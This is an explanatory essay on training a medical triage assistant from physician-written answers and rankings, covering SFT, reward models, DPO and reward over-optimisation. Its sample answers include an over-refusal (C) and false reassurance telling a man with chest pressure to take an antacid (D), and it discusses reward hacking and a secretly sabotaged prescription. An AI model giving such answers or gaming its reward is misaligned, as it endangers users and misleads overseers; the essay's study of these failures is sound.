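Two careful physicians could differ on whether to recommend aspirin. The NHS and the British Heart Foundation's *Heart attack* page both recommend 300 mg for people who are not allergic, and the Northern Ireland government's nidirect page, *Heart attack*, adds that they should chew it. The American Heart Association's page on warning signs does not mention aspirin. An American physician using that page might leave the decision to the emergency dispatcher, and a grader whose rubric required aspirin would mark down that reply even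 though it was sound.

The physician writes "could be" because nobody can diagnose a heart attack from a chat message. Doctors need blood tests and an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. According to the NHS, most chest pain is not a sign of anything serious, so telling him flatly that he is having a heart attack would be frightening and quite possibly false.

The calm tone has a medical purpose too. Many people having a heart attack wait more than three hours to seek help, according to the American Heart Association's leaflet *Warning signs of heart attack* (2022). Some fear the embarrassment of a false alarm, and others are so afraid of a heart attack that they tell themselves they aren't having one. The man's hope that an antacid will do could come from either fear. The last line of the reply is meant to ease the embarrassment, and follows the British Heart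 Foundation's advice not to worry about wasting paramedics' time.

### Four model answers

Now suppose the model produces four answers of its own, and the physician has to rank them.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Call 999 now. Chest pressure and a heavy arm can be signs of a heart attack, so please don't wait to see if an antacid works. Sit down and rest, and don't drive. If you have aspirin and aren't allergic to it, chew 300 mg. I know this is frightening, but calling is the right thing to do. |
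| B | Chest discomfort has many causes, including acid reflux, muscular strain, anxiety and myocardial ischaemia. Antacids act on stomach acid and do not treat cardiac conditions. Discomfort that extends to the arm may indicate a cardiac cause. Individuals with these symptoms should not drive and should call 999 immediately. |
| C | I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice. Please see a doctor about your symptoms. |
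| D | That sounds uncomfortable, but try not to worry! Pressure like this is usually just indigestion, and you may have slept awkwardly on your arm. Take an antacid, put your feet up for a couple of hours, and see your GP tomorrow if it hasn't gone. |

The physician ranks them A, B, C, D.

A and B both contain the right instruction, so an annotator who checked only for that would rate them equal. But B puts it in the last sentence, after a list that starts with acid reflux, and a man who hopes he has indigestion could stop reading there. B also uses the term "myocardial ischaemia", and few people know that it means too little blood reaching the heart muscle. Developers do work on ordering. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update made GPT-5.2 Instant more reliable at putting the most important information first when users ask for advice.

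B ranks above C because a man who reads B to the end will know to call an ambulance. A generalist could easily rank them the other way, because C is short, polite and modest while B reads like a textbook. Only the sixth guideline makes it clear that safe action matters more than length and tone.

C ranks only slightly above D because neither would get the man an ambulance. C at least leaves him worried and points him towards a doctor, though the appointment may not be until next week. D gives a false explanation for each symptom and a plan for the next few hours that doesn't include getting help. D is also the friendliest of the four answers and engages with the question he asked, so annotators who reward warmth might rank it second.

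The remaining comparisons are easier. A ranks above C because it gives the man everything he needs, while C gives him almost nothing. B over D is a useful training pair because the coldest answer beats the warmest on safety. A over D is so obvious that it probably teaches little. thezvi similarly complains that the right answer is overdetermined in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do in a difficult case.

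### The stored records

The written answer becomes one record for supervised fine-tuning, and the ranking becomes six preference pairs. In the real file, each cell would hold the full text.

| Record | Prompt | Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal response | Chest-pain message | Physician's reply | None |
| Pair 1 | Chest-pain message | A | B |
| Pair 2 | Chest-pain message | A | C |
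| Pair 3 | Chest-pain message | A | D |
| Pair 4 | Chest-pain message | B | C |
| Pair 5 | Chest-pain message | B | D |
| Pair 6 | Chest-pain message | C | D |

This format omits the physician's reasons and how much better the preferred answer is in each pair. The answers in pair 1 differ in order and wording, while in pair 4 a life may depend on the difference, but the training procedure that adjusts the model's parameters handles both labels the same way.

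The preferred answer in pair 6 is C, a refusal. If the developer saves money by keeping one randomly chosen pair per prompt, there is a one in six chance that the only training example from this prompt will favour a refusal. The developer could guard against this by asking the physician to also mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. C and D would both be marked unacceptable, even though C ranks higher.

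### Why C is a safety failure

C contains nothing false or offensive, and it would pass a check that counts harmful statements. But the man is deciding what to do in the next few minutes, and he can follow C exactly by taking an antacid and phoning his doctor's surgery on Monday.

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec had rules called "Provide information without giving regulated advice" and "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", both of which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. C does not meet the first rule because it provides no information, not even the NHS's public instruction to call 999. A developer might still defend C by citing rules against playing doctor, and an annotator who remembered only the rule on regulated advice could mistake it for a model answer.

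OpenAI itself has rejected such a broad reading, denying rumours that spread on LinkedIn in 2025 that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, said ChatGPT was never a replacement for expert advice but can still help people understand complex medical topics.

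The rules on dangerous requests don't justify C either. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", meaning an answer that helps as far as safety allows. A man with chest pain who asks whether to wait is not asking for help to hurt anyone. C is therefore an over-refusal, and it could lead to his death, whereas most over-refusals only waste the user's time and try their patience.

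Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". They suggest that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to treat covering itself as more important than meeting the person's needs, and carry that trait into unrelated conversations. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training generalises, and the passage doesn't measure the effect. If they are right, a developer who rewards C for its caution will also make the model worse outside medicine.

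### Changing one fact at a time

If the writer were 20 and nothing else changed, the ideal response would stay almost exactly the same. Older people are more likely to have heart problems, but the NHS's criteria for calling 999 include no age limit.

Suppose the pain is different too. The 20-year-old's arm feels normal, and his chest hurts only when he presses on one spot. The NHS's list of common causes doesn't cover pain on pressing, so the physician has to draw on clinical training. Tenderness of this kind makes a strained muscle more likely but doesn't rule out a heart problem. It is now more useful to ask whether the pain began after an injury or exercise, as a strain usually does, than to ask about aspirin. In the reply, the physician can suggest that he rest the muscle and see a GP, or family doctor, if the pain keeps coming back. The physician should also list signs of an emergency,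 such as breathlessness or pain that spreads.

The old ranking no longer holds for this user. With an answer like A, the user would call an ambulance for what is probably a sore muscle. C's suggestion to see a doctor is close to the NHS's advice for pain that comes and goes. Even D's plan to rest and see a GP would be roughly right, though it would still be too confident.

If the whole message is "My chest hurts, should I take an antacid?", the physician can't tell which case this is, but asking only questions would delay someone who needs an ambulance. A better reply lists the emergency signs, tells the user to call an ambulance if any apply, and then asks how long the pain has lasted.

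The question may also leave out the user's country. Mayo Clinic's wording, "911 or your local emergency number", avoids the worst mistakes. Emergency numbers are easy to mix up. In Britain, 111 reaches an advice line for less urgent problems, but in New Zealand it is the number for an ambulance, as St John's page shows.

Sometimes the missing fact is in an earlier conversation. In one of the new Model Spec examples that thezvi reproduces, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old order email mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the preferred reply, the model raises the allergy before placing the order. A model with a record of the man's aspirin allergy should likewise tell him not to take aspirin.

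The guidance does not settle some variations of the question. If a user's only symptoms are mild chest pain and nausea, the NHS's heart attack page directs them to 111, while its chest pain page, which was due for review in August 2026, directs them to 999. Two physicians who each checked an official source could therefore write different ideal responses, and a reviewer would have no good reason to correct either unless the annotation guidelines named the page to follow.

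A model cannot learn which facts mattered from the original record alone. The age, the heavy arm, the half hour and the antacid all appear together, and the rule "send everyone with chest pain to 999" fits the record as well as the physician's reasoning does. Pretraining helps because the model has read a great deal about heart attacks, but the developer still needs groups of prompts that differ in a single fact, including some in which the change does not affect the answer.

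### A forged prescription and a child's dose

Refusal is sometimes correct. Suppose a user asks the model to write a prescription for sleeping pills and sign it with a real doctor's name. The model produces two answers. In one, it says it can't write a prescription in a doctor's name and offers to help the user prepare for an appointment about poor sleep. In the other, it calls the user a criminal and writes a paragraph about the dangers of addiction.

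The annotator should prefer the polite refusal. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be open about not helping, though it need not give its reasons, and they count unrequested moralising as a fault. OpenAI changed its refusal style to safe completion in September 2025, expecting more helpful and transparent replies. The offer to help with the appointment fits that aim.

Both answers refuse, so ranking them can teach a model about tone but not about whether to refuse. To teach a model when to refuse, the annotator needs a third answer in which the model writes the prescription, and should rank it last however courteous it is. A fourth answer might contain a prescription with deliberate errors that any pharmacist would spot. That answer might do less harm than the third, but Askell and Carlsmith object to a model that secretly does poor work while implying that it has done its best.

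In the other request, a mother asks how many millilitres of a liquid fever medicine to give her daughter but leaves out the girl's weight, which determines the dose. The ideal response is to ask for the weight before giving any number. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. This one is, because two reasonable guesses about the weight would lead to different doses. The man with chest pressure could safely receive his main instruction before any question, but the mother can't safely be given a dose until she provides the weight.

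Annotators may find two other answers tempting. One gives a confident figure for an average child, which looks more helpful than a question. The other only tells her to ask a pharmacist, which repeats the fault of C, even though the model could help after asking one question. The preferred text in this record contains no medical information, so an annotator or automatic grader that rewards completeness would choose the wrong answer.

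## How an answer or a ranking changes the model

The physician's work on the chest-pain message produced one ideal response and six preference pairs. For each of these records, the training program computes a number called the loss, which is high when the model's probabilities fit the record badly. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Written answers and rankings need different formulas for the loss.

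In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Research papers call π the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. log is the natural logarithm, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z.

### Learning from a written answer

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the ideal response has n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the loss for supervised fine-tuning is

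L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model gives the physician's next token, given the prompt and the physician's words so far. The term is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes large as the probability approaches 0.

The physician's reply began "Please call 999 now". Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25. The loss is the sum of their negative logarithms, 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 3.22. The product of the probabilities is 0.04, so before training on this reply, the model would open with these exact words one time in 25.

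The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The step pushes up the score of the physician's token with a strength equal to 1 minus the token's probability. That strength is 0.75 for "now" and 0.2 for "999", so the push is strongest where the model was least likely to write what the physician wrote. The step also pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability.

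The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the step also changes its answers to messages that no physician has seen. This is why a few thousand written answers can change a model's general manner, and why a careless answer can do damage well beyond its own prompt.

A low loss is a poor measure of quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the written data. The researchers still made 16 passes, because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept rising. The loss and the ratings probably diverged because a good reply can take many forms, while the loss penalises every departure from the annotator's wording.

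### From a ranking to a reward

A ranking contains no text to imitate beyond the model's own answers, so the developer first has to turn it into numbers. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward r(x, y), and that people choose answer y over answer y′ with probability

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

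Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a wider gap between them makes the choice more predictable.

Suppose the reward model assigns rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 to answers A, B, C and D from the triage example. For a pair of answers to prompt x, with y⁺ preferred and y⁻ rejected, the model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

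| Reward gap | Pairs | Chance that the preferred answer wins | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B, B over C, C over D | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 2 | A over C, B over D | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 3 | A over D | 0.95 | 0.049 |

The mean loss over the six pairs is 0.207. It would be 0.693 if all four answers had the same reward, and 1.87 if the reward model had the order backwards. Training lowers this mean across all the prompts in the dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers often build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number.

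Doubling every reward in the example would cut the mean loss to 0.070 without changing the order, so one ranking cannot determine the size of the gaps. Labels over many similar pairs determine it. If annotators choose answers like A over answers like B about 73% of the time, the gap settles near 1. A reward gap therefore reflects how predictably people choose one answer over another, and it can be small even when the stakes are high.

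### Moving the model towards higher rewards

The language model now has to produce answers with higher rewards without changing too much. Developers express this aim as an objective to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the model's answers. π₀ is the old model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the new model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model.

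Suppose A, B, C and D are the only answers the old model ever gives, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Its average reward is 0.3. A new model that always gave A would have a reward of 2, but its KL would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30. With β at 1, its total would be −0.30, which is lower than the old model's total of 0.3. The model with the highest total lies somewhere between the two.

To find it, take each answer's reward minus its own share of the penalty, r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. If this quantity were higher for A than for C, the developer could improve the total by shifting a little probability from C to A. At the optimum no such shift can help, so the quantity must be the same for all four answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for a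 maximum under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers y, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

With β at 1, the products for the four answers are 0.739, 0.815, 0.400 and 0.074. They add up to 2.028, and dividing each by that sum gives the fourth column below.

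| Answer | Reward | Old probability | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| D | −1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The average reward rises from 0.3 to 1.09 when β is 1, and to 1.62 when β is 0.5. The weaker penalty at 0.5 also lets the model move about three times as far, to a KL divergence of 1.14 instead of 0.39.

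Nobody can compute such a table for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, instead samples answers from the model and approaches the solution in small steps, making an answer more likely if its reward minus the penalty was higher than expected.

### Why the best-ranked answer can stay uncommon

With β at 1, the most common answer after training is B, although the physician ranked A first. The old model gave B three times as often as A, and a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A relative to B by only 2.72. A becomes more common than B only if β is below about 0.91.

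The effect is much stronger for rare answers. Suppose the old model gave A in 0.1% of replies and C took up the difference. With β at 1, training would raise A to about 0.5%. To make A more common than B, the developer would have to set β below 0.18. An answer the old model never gave would stay at zero whatever its reward. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same behaviour in models trained on problems with checkable solutions, where a rare but correct line of reasoning gains only in proportion to how often the model already used it.

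This is one reason to write ideal answers before collecting rankings. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the physician's text, however unlikely it was before, so a kind of answer that appeared once in a thousand replies can come to appear once in ten, and rankings can then promote it. Fine-tuning also gives annotators good answers to rank. If only one reply in a thousand is good, a set of four samples will contain a good one about 0.4% of the time, and the physician will almost always be ranking bad answers.

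A developer could lower β instead, but the formula is less reliable when β is small. It assumes that the model can take on any set of probabilities, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model trained with a small β tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose the old model's variety. The argument covers only rewards that mark an answer right or wrong, and its conclusion is qualitative. Losing a little variety would hardly matter for the man with chest pain, but it would matter more to users who want help with a poem.

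### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is impossible to compute in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels:

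P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs. To compute it, the program needs only the probabilities that the old and new models give to the stored answers, which it can calculate as in supervised fine-tuning.

The triage example is consistent with the algebra. With β at 1, A rises from 0.1 to 0.364, so the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one is 1.29. B rises from 0.3 to 0.402, so its logarithm is 0.29. The difference is 1, which equals the reward gap between A and B.

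When DPO training begins, the new model is a copy of the old one. Both ratios are 1, the predicted chance is 0.5 for every pair, and the loss is 0.693. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model is more wrong about the pair, because its size is proportional to the chance the formula gives the rejected answer. That chance is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 once the gap reaches 1. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model's output could degenerate.

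DPO has the same problem with uncommon answers. In the example, the loss on the pair A over B falls by more than half, from 0.693 to 0.313, but the model still writes B more often than A. The loss would have to drop below 0.288 to reverse that order. Long answers make the order harder to reverse, because small differences in many tokens add up. If the old model's log probability for the rejected answer is higher by 30, and β is 0.1, the loss must fall below 0.049. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general result, and finds that the old model already had the right order for most of the pairs that a DPO-trained model orders correctly. A developer who watches only the loss could therefore greatly overestimate how much of the physician's ranking the model has learned.

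### What each kind of record leaves out

An ideal response does not show which errors to avoid. Suppose the ideal response continues "Please call" with "999", to which the model gives a probability of 0.8. The model gives 0.05 each to "an", as in "an ambulance", and "111", the British line for less urgent problems. "An" is harmless and "111" could delay treatment, but supervised fine-tuning lowers both probabilities equally because nothing in the training example distinguishes them.

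A preference pair can mark a specific error in a model's answer. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote reports on medical images and sometimes compared an image with an earlier examination it had never seen. Researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to discourage the invented comparisons while keeping the reports clinically accurate. Training the model to imitate more reports might not have helped, since radiologists do compare images with earlier ones and a model can learn to write such comparisons without having an earlier image.

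A preference label applies to the whole answer. If the rejected answer is 200 words long and one number in it is wrong, training lowers the probability of the whole text, including the correct parts. Training isolates the error only over many pairs, or when the two answers are otherwise identical. This gives managers a reason to pay for pairs in which one answer is a lightly edited copy of the other, even though such pairs look less natural than independent samples.

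A ranking also shows only how good the answers are relative to each other. Adding 100 to all four rewards in the example would not change any probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. It would not change the trained model either, because the extra factor cancels when Z(x) rescales the total. Rafailov and colleagues prove both points for any added amount that depends only on the prompt. C's reward of zero therefore doesn't mean that C is neutral or acceptable, and a reward of 2 for a chest-pain answer is not comparable with a reward of 2 for a recipe. Only a separate mark, like the one suggested for C and D, can record that an answer is unacceptable.

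The physician also never saw most of the answers the model could write. The reward model scores those by extrapolating from the answers people compared.

### Over-optimising the reward model

Extrapolation causes problems once the language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model. Suppose that in most of the triage data the better answer opens with "Call 999". The reward model may learn to score that opening highly whatever the symptoms, which works well enough for heart attacks. Training then makes the language model open that way more often, until it gives the same advice for a sore knee. The reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

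*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising a language model too far against a reward model. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could buy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing.

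For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. On this curve, the gain falls back to zero when d reaches 2.72 times its value at the peak. A developer who keeps training well past the peak could therefore finish with a model that has an excellent proxy score but is no better than it was before reinforcement learning.

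Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why true quality falls short of the proxy's score. If the score is true quality plus random error, picking the highest scores partly means picking answers whose errors happened to raise them. Ordinary noise of this kind makes the real gain smaller than the gain in proxy score, but cannot by itself turn it into a loss. The loss comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data, for which a feature that used to indicate quality no longer does. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy scores very long answers highly, and the researchers had seen optimised models write at length when a short answer would have been preferable.

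Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, much as ending the run early would, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

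Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between quality and distance from the starting model, but the decline in quality remained and may have worsened.

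The most recent work asks how far a given number of comparisons allows a model to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, that

gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, s is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best guess for the quality of any other answer is the average. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

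They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model to label the comparisons. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the best attainable gain closely followed the square root of log M, even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. That square root grows by only 40% when the developer pays for 500 times as many judgements. If the result holds for human rankings, a small set of them justifies only a small move away from the old model, and a developer who lowers β without buying more rankings mostly gets over-optimisation.

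These results have limits. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in its square root. The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, so it did not test the effect of more rankings of the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted a fixed stock of sampled answers instead of training a language model, and they leave human preferences and real training to future work. A gold model is also more reliable than people, who get tired and can miss a wrong drug dose in a fluent paragraph. The added noise imitates random labelling errors, but none of these simulations includes errors that annotators share, such as preferring answers that only look right.

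### Fresh rankings for each version

Training changes which answers the model produces, so the old rankings become less relevant. In the triage example with β at 0.5, C and D together fall from 60% of replies to about 5%. The reward model learned a good deal about how to tell A from D, but that distinction now hardly matters. It has to tell one version of A from another instead, perhaps by whether the reply mentions an aspirin allergy, and no physician has compared those versions. The old data also lacks examples of new faults, such as the needless ambulance, because the old model did not produce them.

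Developers therefore collect rankings of the new model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues extended their curve to this case, assuming its constants stay the same from round to round. Dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Fresh data does not reduce the loss from random noise, which the constant a already includes.

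In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds experimentally. In each round, a gold model labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the language model's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which fits a logarithmic pattern, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

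Training the reward model on the rankings from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest, so old comparisons keep some value even after the language model has changed. Restarting the language model from its fine-tuned version in every round was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, a model that had already over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The language model in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a commercial system, but the case for keeping an undamaged copy to return to seems strong at any size.

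### One full update cycle

For the health website's assistant, one complete update might run as follows.

1. The developer collects prompts and sets some aside for testing. For InstructGPT, the researchers divided them by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training data also supplied test prompts.
2. Physicians write ideal responses to some of the training prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them.
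3. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and physicians rank them.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the resulting pairs, together with pairs from earlier rounds, and checks how often it picks the preferred answer in pairs it has not seen. With DPO, this step drops out.
5. Reinforcement learning or DPO moves the language model towards the preferred kinds of answer, with β as the price of moving. The developer saves copies along the way.
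6. Physicians compare answers from the saved copies without knowing which copy wrote which. If the reward is still rising but the physicians have begun to prefer an earlier copy, the developer keeps the earlier one.
7. The chosen copy takes the held-out tests. If it passes, the developer can release it. If not, the developer collects rankings of its answers and returns to step 4, starting the language model again from the fine-tuned version.

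The tests in step 7 need people and prompts that were not used in training. A model trained on the judgements of 40 annotators may have learned only what those 40 like. For InstructGPT, the researchers hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

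The triage assistant's held-out prompts should include the variations on the original message, such as the 20-year-old whose chest hurts only when he presses on it, along with the forged prescription and the child's dose. The developer should compare the new version with the current one on each group separately. If emergencies make up most of the test, a model that sends everyone to 999 could raise the average score while giving the wrong advice to every user with a strained muscle.

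Physicians can write new answers and rankings for whatever the model gets wrong. But once the developer trains the model on a test prompt it failed, a correct answer to that prompt no longer shows that the model can handle unseen cases, so the next round also needs new test prompts.

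## Experiments comparing written answers with rankings

A developer with a fixed number of physician hours can spend them on ideal responses, on rankings, or on some of each. The cleanest way to compare the two would be to train copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same physicians, and vary only whether the physicians write responses or rank them. Using equal numbers of written responses and rankings would not make the test fair, because a response takes longer to produce. In OpenAI's book-summary project, an annotator could make three or four comparisons in the time it took to write one summary. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed annotation budget between the two kinds of training, for models under 10 billion parameters. It assumes that the prompts already exist and that both kinds of training take the same staff time.

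Researchers usually fine-tune a model on written answers, train it further on rankings, and measure the improvement. This shows what rankings add to written answers, but not how much the model would have improved if the same money had been spent on more written answers.

### InstructGPT's four versions of one model

In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, annotators compared answers to customers' prompts from four versions of GPT-3. They liked the model trained with RLHF (InstructGPT) best, followed by the model fine-tuned on written answers, GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, and plain GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time, so a few well-chosen examples closed part of the gap without any further training.

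The effect of adding rankings is harder to interpret. The final model was trained on both written answers and rankings, but no version was trained with the extra annotation work spent on more written answers instead. The result therefore doesn't separate the value of rankings from the value of more human work. RLHF also used about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, though the two together used less than 2% as much as pretraining.

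A side experiment shows that the choice of written answers matters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both public collections of language tasks. On customers' prompts, both models did worse than the one fine-tuned on 13,000 answers. The public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while more than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing.

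InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%) in tasks where the answer should have drawn only on the text supplied. InstructGPT was trained on both written answers and rankings, so this comparison does not separate their effects. The model also sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer, a new fault that probably came from the rankings. The researchers suspected this happened because they had instructed annotators to reward humility about uncertain knowledge, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly.

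### What a thousand written answers can do

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to train a model without rankings. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of commercial systems on 300 new prompts.

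The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the one from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

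The result shows that training on a small set of good answers can improve a model a lot. It is weaker evidence about the value of rankings. OpenAI built DaVinci003 on a different pretrained model, so LIMA's lead over it could come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues also didn't train LIMA further on rankings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much rankings would have improved it.

The smaller experiments in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" had better controls. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of 2,000 examples and had GPT-3.5 grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles, although the two sites differ in other ways. Adding more examples without more variety made little difference.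 Adding 30 handmade conversations to the large model's training data greatly improved its replies in conversations of several turns.

Safety was harder to teach this way. In 13 of the 1,000 examples, the researchers had written a full or partial refusal with an explanation. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. This makes sense if a small dataset mostly teaches format, because a well-formatted answer can still be unsafe, like answer D in the triage example, which told a man with chest pressure to take an antacid.

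Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) soon supported the point about quality. Meta got notably better results when it set aside millions of examples from outside sources and used a smaller number from its own vendors. It stopped collecting written answers at 27,540. It also found that answers from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so the number of answers a developer buys is a poor guide to their quality.

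### Meta's case for rankings

Before they stopped collecting written answers, the Llama 2 researchers compared 180 answers by annotators with answers from the fine-tuned model. The model's answers were often as good, so the researchers shifted effort from writing answers to comparing them. They eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every written answer. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and the team used them to train five successive versions of the model with RLHF. The reward models were still improving with more data when the paper came out.

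According to Meta's own reward models, the third version overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety. Those reward models had helped train the system, so the researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge. It gave the final version a smaller lead, with a win rate above 60%. But on about 4,000 prompts testing helpfulness, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time, so the two were roughly even.

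*Llama 2* offers an explanation for the value of rankings. Annotators' writing varies widely, and a model fine-tuned on it learns from the careless answers as well as the good ones. The model also can't be expected to write much better than the best annotator. But a person comparing two answers can recognise a good one that they could not have written.

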